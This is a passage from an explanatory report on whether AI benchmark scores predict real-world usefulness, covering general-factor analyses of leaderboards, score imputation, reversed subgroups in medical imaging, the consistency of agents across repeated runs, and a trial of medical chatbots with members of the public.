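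The tool works better for broad subjects than for specific jobs. About 89% of the top 20 results were at least partly relevant for academic topics, compared with 56% for practical requests such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues think this may be because the benchmarks contain few items about such requests. If the supplier searched for payment plans on prepayment meters and found nothing, it would have good reason to write its own test items, although the tool might have missed existing ones and the search wouldn't show whether the supplier's assistant gets such questions wrong.

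Even when a buyer finds plenty of relevant items, the choice of model can depend on which items they use. Some models that ranked near the top on the multiple-choice questions in Hindu_Knowledge ranked near the bottom on items about Hinduism from HellaSwag, a passage-completion test. The two sets of items covered the same subject but differed in format and in the particular facts they tested.

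## Studies of whether benchmark scores predict one another

In large tables of results, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most of the others. Two tests of one subject can rank models very differently, as the items about Hinduism show, but this seems to be uncommon. The general agreement between benchmarks is the strongest statistical argument for a single index. If an index can predict results on tests that were not used to compute it, a buyer may reasonably hope that it also predicts results at work.

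### One factor behind many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, supposes that each score has two sources: a hidden factor that affects all the tests, and a remainder that belongs to one test alone. With standardised scores,

score = loading × factor + remainder

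A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations, and adds another factor if one isn't enough.

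A statistical factor behind correlated scores does not have to be an ability. If newer models are trained on more data of every kind, their scores in law and programming will rise together even if the two skills are unrelated.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu cites an earlier study of 591 models, in which Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of the variation in the 96 configurations' scores.

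Zhu decided how many factors to keep by comparing the real scores with random numbers in a table of the same size. The strongest factor in the real scores accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, against 1.79 for random numbers. The second strongest accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random numbers can produce, so Zhu kept only one factor.

Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In GDPval, for example, a judge compares two models' answers to a professional task, and in τ³-Banking a model has to update a bank's records according to the bank's policies. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed before the analysis. They should have if skill at work were distinct from skill at exams, but they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

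Zhu then removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the work-like benchmarks, the plain average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation among models left out of the fitting. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81% and cut the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). A single index therefore loses a little information. On a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, using three factors instead would reduce the typical error from about 7.1 points to 6.5.

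This gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but with two methods that use decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average. The gain was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks, 0.048 on average, than for the work-like tests. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard should publish separate benchmark scores as well as an index.

The 77% is impressive, but the predictors for each work-like test included the other three work-like tests, and Zhu did not test how well academic scores alone would predict the four. Artificial Analysis also ran every benchmark itself under a single harness. This makes the scores comparable but may strengthen the correlations, because a harness that handicaps a model on one test may handicap it on several. Some models also scored far from their predictions. On GDPval, where three factors explained 88% of the variation, Grok 4.3 without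 reasoning did more than one standard deviation better than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among those that did much worse than predicted.

### How much is due to date and size

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from putting old and new models in one table. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. A buyer usually chooses among models on sale at the same time, so the relevant correlation is the one that remains after allowing for date. If two benchmarks correlate at r with each other and each correlates at d with release date, that correlation is

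(r − d²) / (1 − d²)

With r at 0.79 and d at 0.7, it is about 0.59. There would still be a general factor, but scores on one benchmark would predict scores on another much less reliably.

Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor then accounted for 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the 96 configurations are too few to say how much of the factor is due to date. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window.

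Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult items from BIG-bench. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. The remaining correlation is still well above zero, so the general factor reflects more than model size.

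The share of variation that the largest factor explains is a poor guide to how many abilities models have, because technical choices can change it a lot. Stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together, cut this share from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data, while a similar change raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's data. Zhu also cites one team that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, partly because they used different rules for deciding which factors to keep. The correlations between benchmark scores depend less on these choices.

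Kearns also tested whether these methods can predict the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones. For each task, Kearns fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the top 20%. Predictions were less accurate for the top-scoring models, which a buyer is most likely to consider. The average squared error of Kearns's own method rose from 0.86 on the scores it was fitted to to 1.16 on the top scores, and from 1.7 to 5.9 on a task about the timing of events. Scaling laws had an average error of 1.47 on the top scores, but the advantage of Kearns's method over them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

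### Filling in missing scores

If benchmarks overlap this much, a developer could run a few and estimate the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in the table had a score. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the others with a method from recommender systems, the software that guesses how a customer would rate a film:

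prediction = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

The model's offset reflects its general strength, and the benchmark's offset reflects how easy the test is. The correction multiplies each of two numbers for the model by the matching number for the benchmark, then adds the products. Using two numbers worked better than using any other count. Across the completed table, one of the two dimensions mostly orders the models by general strength. The other contrasts tests of coding and long documents with tests of web search and competition mathematics.

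The team measured the errors in several ways:

| Scores known for the model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| A random half | 4.6 |
| Five well-chosen benchmarks | 3.9 |
| One random score, new model | 9.2 |
| Five random scores, new model | 4.8 |
| Ten random scores, new model | 2.6 |

The test on the 27 new models was realistic because the program learned only from models released earlier. But the median error of 0.5 points reported for Grok 3 Beta understates the method's error, because known scores count as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, ten of them known, so the median is the smallest error among the eleven actual predictions and shows very little about the other ten. The result for the five well-chosen benchmarks has a related problem, since the team chose them using the same table on which it measured the error.

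An error of 4 or 5 points is also less impressive if a cruder guess does nearly as well. On HELM, a separate collection of results, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for always guessing a benchmark's median score. Its advantage was clearer on Every Eval Ever, a larger collection, where the errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points. In August 2026 the team repeated the main test on a bigger table of its own, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the error was 4.4 points.

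BenchPress put two models in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. It was less accurate among the highest-scoring models. A buyer who used its predictions to shortlist the top tenth of models on a benchmark would typically get about 72% of the shortlist right.

Benchmarks can predict one another even when their subjects differ. Hiding all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted, such as the other mathematics tests, did not detectably change the prediction errors, which fits the idea of a general factor. However, the method needs similar models to learn from, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that it is unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths resembles no other in the table.

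They also tried predicting each benchmark from the single other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. For half of the benchmarks, that correlation was 0.97 or higher. These did worst:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Strongest correlation, ignoring sign | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (OLMES suite) | Safe behaviour | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| MRCR v1 | Recall from long texts | 0.68 | 4.9 |
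| HealthBench | Health conversations | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading documents | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Calling software functions | 0.85 | 11.4 |

BenchPress, which uses all of a model's known scores, may predict these five benchmarks better. But two of the five test abilities close to the electricity supplier's concerns, namely safety and the use of other software. ComplexFuncBench had the highest correlation of the five but also by far the largest error.

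Many of the very high correlations are less reliable than they look. GDPval correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a web-search test, but only five models had scores on both. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7% chance of correlating at 0.85 or more in either direction, so comparing one benchmark with dozens of others will probably turn up a correlation that strong by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about this pair. All five were leading models, and the strongest overall tended to come first on both tests.

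### Tests of common sense

A general factor doesn't guarantee that a test predicts the skill it is meant to measure. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQA and Physical IQA) and eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising an indirect request, or judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

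Two of the eight tasks, False Beliefs (about characters' mistaken beliefs) and TRIP (about physical events), gave consistently good results. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a prediction on five families of models and applied it to a sixth. Model size and tests unrelated to common sense explained only 4% of the variation in TRIP accuracy. Adding the commonsense scores raised this to 45%. For False Beliefs, the figure rose from below zero to 48%. A figure below zero means that the predictions were worse than giving every model the average score. For sarcasm and for speakers' emotions, the figure stayed below zero whichever scores they added.

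Picking a model by its commonsense score would often have meant picking the wrong one for another task. A model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on another task by an average of six places out of 23, and the two top-three lists typically shared about one model. Choosing a test from the same area as the task, such as social reasoning, was little help, because tests and tasks from the same area correlated less strongly overall than those from different areas.

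Repairing the benchmarks didn't improve how well their scores predicted scores on other benchmarks. Three of the four revised versions ranked the models much as the originals did. The fourth, WinoWhat, which rewords the items in WinoGrande, produced a different ranking, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. The faults that audits found in coding and mathematics benchmarks are well worth fixing, but fixing them won't necessarily make the scores better predictors.

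Some of these weak results may be due to noise. The task about speakers' emotions had only 31 items, so a model's score could easily be 9 points too high or too low by chance. Noise reduces correlations according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of task)

where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't due to chance. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48. The models were also fairly old, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and 23 models are too few to separate common sense from general strength with any precision. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and other test scores, none of the correlations remained statistically significant.

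The study is therefore better evidence against broad claims about commonsense benchmarks than for the claim that they predict nothing. It also scores models on every task by the probabilities they assign to fixed answers, so even its "downstream" tasks don't resemble the way customers use models.

### Safety scores and general capability

In safety testing, a strong general factor can be a reason to doubt what a benchmark measures. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used the first principal component of many capability benchmarks as a measure of general capability, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

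In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled two years later, however, the OLMES safety suite was the hardest benchmark to predict from any other single benchmark, and its weight on the general dimension was among the five lowest of the 133 benchmarks. Its closest match was HumanEval, a programming test. So at least one current safety measure contains information that capability scores mostly lack, though a single suite can't show whether safety benchmarks as a group have changed since 2024.

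A safety test isn't valid just because its scores are independent of capability, since random scores would be too. If stronger models really do give fewer dangerous answers about medicines, a good test of those answers should correlate with capability, so a high correlation doesn't make a test useless. It only means that a buyer who already knows a model's capability score learns little more from its safety score.

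### Predicting individual items

Another approach predicts whether a model will succeed on a particular item instead of predicting its average. Psychologists often use a curve for this, which Kearns adapts to language models:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success. But analysts normally estimate an item's difficulty from models' results on that item, so the curve can't predict a model's success on a request that no model has tried.

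Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by describing each item by what it demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge, and had a language model rate items from 63 tasks on every scale. They then used the results of 15 models to profile the demands each model can meet. A predictor that used the ratings did better than predictors that used the items' text directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen.

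A profile of this kind suits a buyer better than a single index. The electricity supplier could rate a sample of its own chats and predict the success of each one, without deciding which benchmark category a chat about a house move belongs to. This would also account for differences in difficulty between tasks in the same domain, which reweighting can't.

It would probably still miss the false confirmations. A request for a payment plan is short and easy to understand, so it would get low ratings for reasoning and knowledge. The difficulty is in the billing software's reply, which isn't part of the request.

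### Failures that every model shares

Correlations across models depend only on the differences between models, so a failure that all of them share does not affect the result. Suppose five assistants score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an index and correctly handle 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% of the supplier's ordinary chats, but all five get every prepayment request wrong. The correlation between the index and the share of all chats handled correctly is 1, and the supplier would be right to choose the assistant with the highest score. But customers with prepayment meters would still get a false confirmation every time. If the supplier tested prepayment requests separately, all five would score zero, and the correlation with the index would be undefined because the test scores would not vary.

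Models are quite likely to share a failure when its cause is outside the model, as it is here. The studies of score tables therefore provide evidence about how models rank, but hardly any about whether a particular failure exists. They also compare models on fixed sets of items, so they don't show whether the ranking holds when the cases change.

BenchPress predicts the scores themselves, so it could in principle estimate how often a system fails if its table included a column of failure rates from deployment. Several firms could supply those rates by running many models on the same requests. The closest column the table has now is the Chatbot Arena rating, and nearly all the others are tests. Zhu likewise says that a benchmark could pass both the factor test and the prediction test without predicting performance on professional tasks.

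Such a column would help more with common failures than with rare ones. If the supplier's false confirmations rose from 5 a day to 100, the rate would go up by 1.9 percentage points, less than half of BenchPress's typical error of 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not suggest that developers abandon benchmarks whose scores they can predict. Running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, which the predicted score does not.

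## Experiments that break scores down by subgroup, site and repeated run

Experimenters can test whether a ranking holds on other cases by running the same models on data from elsewhere and splitting the results by group, site or repeated attempt. Some of the best-known experiments of this kind, on programs that recognise objects in photographs, produced results fairly favourable to benchmarks.

### When a ranking survives new data

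In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on newly collected photographs. Accuracy fell, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Two years later John Miller and colleagues reported a similar pattern under other kinds of distribution shift, where the cases a system is later used on differ from those it was trained or tested on. They called the pattern "accuracy on the line". When each model's accuracy on the new data is plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the points fall close to a straight line.

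To get a straight line, researchers first convert both accuracies to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this probit scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose every model scores half a unit lower on the new data. A model that scored 84.1% then scores 69.1%, and one that scored 97.7% scores 93.3%. The original scores put the two models in the right order but overstate their accuracy on the new data, by 15 points for the first and about 4 for the second. A buyer who knew the line could correct for this, but finding the line requires results from several models on the new data.

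Accuracy on the line also seemed reassuring about spurious correlations, which are patterns that raise a model's accuracy on the original data and lower it elsewhere. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) gives the example of a marking on one hospital's X-rays that correlates with a disease. A model that relies on the marking could miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use it. If the best models owed much of their lead to such correlations, they should have fallen behind on new data, but they mostly stayed ahead.

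### Subsets where better models do worse

An average over all the new cases can still hide a reversal. Suppose three models have these accuracies:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| New hospital, 40% of patients | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| New hospital, other 60% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| New hospital, all patients | 62% | 67% | 72% |

Over all patients, the three models rank in the same order at the new hospital as at the original one. But for 60% of the patients, the top-ranked model is the worst of the three.

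Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in real data. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models using more than 35 designs. They measured each model's accuracy on original data held back from training, then recorded whether it was right about each item in the new data.

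Their search program, OODSelect, picks a fixed number S of the new items. It looks for the items on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the original data. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the program gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce

correlation + λ(S − sum of weights)²

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises a selection that is larger or smaller than S. A random 60% of the models are used to select the items, another 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations.

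A correlation of −0.3 or lower counted as a reversal. The largest reversed subsets were:

| New data | Models | Items | Share in subset | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 710 | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
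| Photographs of objects | 4,200 | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays had a reversed subset that covered more than half of the new data. The models were trained on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the new images came from a single institution that had contributed to none of them. In a subset of 30,000 images, 42% of the total, the correlation and the rank correlation were both −0.99, so the order of the models was almost exactly reversed. The reversal was much weaker in the largest subset, of 55,000 images, where the correlation is −0.46 in the paper's table and −0.60 in one of its charts. Models with better overall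 accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range appears to come from the sizes of the largest reversed subsets, and the claim is too strong at both ends. For the sketches, at 6%, the rank correlation is positive, so models with better average scores still tended to rank higher on the subset. For the X-rays, the rank correlation of −0.32 shows only a weak tendency for the ranking to reverse, which doesn't mean the best model came last.

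Correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If the three models in the example scored 70.0%, 69.9% and 69.8% on a subset, the correlation would be about as negative as if they had scored 70%, 65% and 60%. A hospital would need the accuracies themselves to know how many patients its choice of model affects.

### Whether the search creates the reversal

When two models are compared on thousands of images, a search is almost bound to find a group of images on which the weaker model beats the stronger one. If the models are right on 80% and 90% of images and make their mistakes independently, the weaker model alone is right on 8% of the images. The stronger model scores 0% on that 8%, even though the images have nothing in common except chance.

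Salaudeen and colleagues found that the reversals largely persisted in models that had played no part in the selection, whereas reversals caused by luck should have disappeared. They also selected the X-ray images using one family of model designs and took the results from a different family. The strength of the correlation changed, but the conclusion held.

Several comparisons rule out simpler explanations for the reversal. Random subsets of the X-rays kept a strongly positive correlation once they contained a few hundred images. The images that models most often got wrong mostly gave correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the reversal. Choosing the images least like the original data often gave positive correlations, so looking unusual doesn't produce it either. The search chose subsets of different sizes separately, yet they shared more images than expected by chance.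 It also found no large reversal among the sketches, as it should have if it could produce one from any data.

These checks are limited because they test new models on the same images. They show that many models behave this way on these X-rays, but not that the pattern will hold for new patients. To test that, someone would have to describe the subset, pick out matching patients from new records and see whether the order reverses again. So far, the descriptions are poor. Pleural labels, sex, race and the presence of medical devices differed between the X-ray subset and the full set, but none of these defines the subset. When the team had AI models describe the subsets of ordinary photographs, the answers were inconsistent and included "extreme weather conditions" for a set of sketches.

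Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions stay the same with rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers. Their results support this for the X-rays and the toxic comments but contradict it for the sketches and hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive in the largest subsets that they count as reversed. A few unusual models may be responsible for those two reversals.

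The reversals also mostly disappeared for vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can classify pictures without training on the specific task. The correlation between their accuracies on the original data and on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 and was 0.94 for the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to expect the same reversals in general-purpose models that a buyer uses without training them on its own data.

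The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim in the published abstract, where Salaudeen and colleagues write that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of cases. In the preprint, they had written "is often". Even the narrower claim gives a hospital that trains its own X-ray model a good reason to compare candidate models separately on the patients it worries about most.

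### Subgroups missing from the records

Medical researchers had already found large failures in models with good average scores. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) traces many of them to labels that are too coarse. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. A model can do well on the common kinds and badly on a rarer one, but the results contain no separate figure for the rarer kind because the test data labels them all "lung cancer". The paper calls this hidden stratification and reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

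They used three methods to find such subsets. Experts can list the subtypes beforehand and label the test images accordingly, which gives the clearest results but finds only subtypes that someone thought of. Auditors can instead search the model's errors for a common feature. In the third method, a program groups similar images without labels, and people then check whether any group has an unusually high error rate.

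Splitting results by age, sex or hospital is standard practice in medicine, but it can only reveal failures that follow the categories in the records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures doctors care about do not always match those categories. For example, a difference in how a scanner produces its images might not appear in any patient's file. Programs that group images automatically can miss such differences too, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). They usually group images by a neural network's internal summaries of them, but training encourages the network to ignore features irrelevant to its task, such as differences between scanners. The summaries may then lack the feature that explains the errors.

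A test can also give the same score to models that perform differently elsewhere, rather than favoring the worse model as it did in the reversed subsets. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. Repeating the same training from a different random starting point may produce models that score equally on the usual test, because the data allow many solutions that fit equally well. For example, two versions of an X-ray model might both score 90% at the original hospital, then 86% and 74% at a new one. If the new hospital replaced the first version with the second because their original scores matched, its error rate could nearly double, from 14% to 26%.

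### How well an average represents its parts

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) look for uneven performance within language benchmarks. Their measure, HARMONY, ranges from 0 to 1 and is meant to be high when the average score represents the benchmark's parts well.

The calculation begins by sorting the items into groups. Two items go together if the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible words of its answer, so each model can have its own grouping. The next step is to find the model's accuracy in each group and give the group a weight:

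weight ∝ share of items × exp(−((group accuracy − average accuracy) ÷ b)²)

The exponential is 1 for a group whose accuracy equals the average, and it shrinks quickly as the two move apart. The number b, which is at least 2 percentage points, sets how quickly. After scaling the weights to add up to 1,

HARMONY = −Σ weight × log(weight) ÷ log(number of groups)

This is entropy, a standard measure of evenness. It is 1 when every group has the same weight and 0 when one group has all the weight.

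Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed items that were very similar to others, which usually raised HARMONY, and scored the models again. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, but it changed substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, and the change there was often statistically significant. PubMedQA's original average therefore depended partly on how many near-duplicates of each kind of question the test contained.

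The procedure may partly create this contrast, because it removes more items from benchmarks with low HARMONY. By the paper's formula, a benchmark with a HARMONY score of 0.9 loses about 7% of its items, and one with a score of 0.5 loses about 24%. Removing more items usually changes the average more, even if the benchmark isn't unusually fragile.

HARMONY also combines uneven accuracy and uneven numbers of items, which a buyer would want to keep apart. A system that scores 95, 95, 95 and 55 in four equally large domains has a HARMONY of 0.79. A system that scores 80 in all four has a HARMONY of only 0.42 if one domain has 85% of the items and the others have 5% each, even though its average matches its score in every domain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed the measure to reflect both kinds of unevenness and recommend using it alongside the results for each group. Those results are more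 useful to a buyer, who can reweight them for a different task mix.

As two of the open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, were trained on more text, their HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, while their average accuracy changed only slightly. Larger models had more even scores in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even scores in the Qwen and Llama families, so a buyer can't assume that a bigger model has fewer weak spots. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also warn that a high HARMONY value doesn't rule out contamination or a mismatch with real use, since it covers only the items already in the benchmark.

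### Running the same task again

Averages also combine repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose two agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, each succeed 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, every time it tries. The other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If they attempt each task eight times:

| | Average success | Succeeds all eight times | Succeeds at least once |
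|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable agent | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| Predictable agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight attempts. Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k, and the chance of succeeding at least once pass@k. A programmer who can test the code and ask again might prefer this unpredictable agent, because a second attempt usually fixes a failure. A company that processes refunds without supervision would probably prefer an agent that always fails the same tasks, once it has identified those tasks and given them to its staff.

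The best way to test for a fault also depends on whether it occurs at random or only with certain wordings. The electricity supplier's assistant gets a quarter of its prepayment requests wrong. If every request has the same 25% chance of failure, a single trial will miss the fault 75% of the time, but eight trials of one request will miss it only 10% of the time. If some wordings always fail and the others never do, repeating one wording adds no information, so the tester should try different ones.

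Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency with

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, and a task that succeeds half the time counts as 0. The unpredictable agent therefore gets 0.8² = 0.64, and the predictable one gets 1.

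These values are based on the agents' true success rates. With only a few attempts, measured consistency tends to be too high, because an agent can succeed every time by luck. With five attempts per task, as Rabanser and colleagues used, the unpredictable agent's measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

An agent that fails every task every time also gets a consistency of 1, so high consistency doesn't imply quality. But average accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At 99% success, consistency can't be lower than 0.96, and at 90% it can't be lower than 0.64, but at 60% it can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. A nearly perfect score therefore leaves little room for inconsistency, at least on the benchmark's own tasks, while a middling score is compatible with almost any level of it.

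### Fifteen models under varied conditions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

Each model attempted every task five times. Where they could, the team set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the choice of words, to zero. Any remaining variation then came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. The team also:

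- reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning
- made the tools fail with a probability of 20%
- changed the names and formats in the tools' data
- asked each agent how confident it was after it finished
- had a language model check the τ-bench records for broken rules, such as wrong charges or missing identity checks

They calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from the results. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately so that averaging doesn't obscure rare but serious harm.

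Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

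Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Reworded instructions were harder for them, although somewhat less so for the newest models. Benchmarks normally use one wording per task, so an agent that is sensitive to wording may do worse with customers than its score suggests.

Newer agents' confidence ratings were better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rated at 80% confidence succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which tasks went wrong. An agent that reports 80% for every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reviewer decide what to check. The agents' ability to separate successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't, and it got worse in some of the most recent models.

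The newest models also broke far fewer rules, so reliability improved in that respect. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Some of the apparent unreliability came from the benchmark. Removing the 24 faulty tasks improved calibration, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing them did not always improve consistency.

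The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so it can't show how reliable these models are in general, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues also note that other researchers might reasonably define or combine the measures differently, which could change how fast reliability appears to improve. The study makes a more convincing case that accuracy and consistency are separate, because this follows from the arithmetic and fits the measurements. It does not test whether more consistent agents cause fewer problems for customers.

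Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required level of reliability should depend on how much an agent does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without supervision. This assumes that the reviewer notices the failures, which the experiment could not test because no people took part.

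## Trials that compare test scores with results in human hands

The agents in the reliability experiments worked alone, but many deployed systems are used by a person who decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer. Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure how access to such a system affects people's results. Because they assign access at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so any difference in results too large to be chance must come from access to the system. If researchers also test the same models without people, they can see how much of the models' measured ability remains when people use them.

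### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined having the symptoms. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

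Three groups could consult a chat model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
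| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

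The models and the participants worked on the same scenarios, so differences in task mix or difficulty can't explain the fall from over 90% to under 35%. The marking may explain part of it, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more would have had more chances to match.

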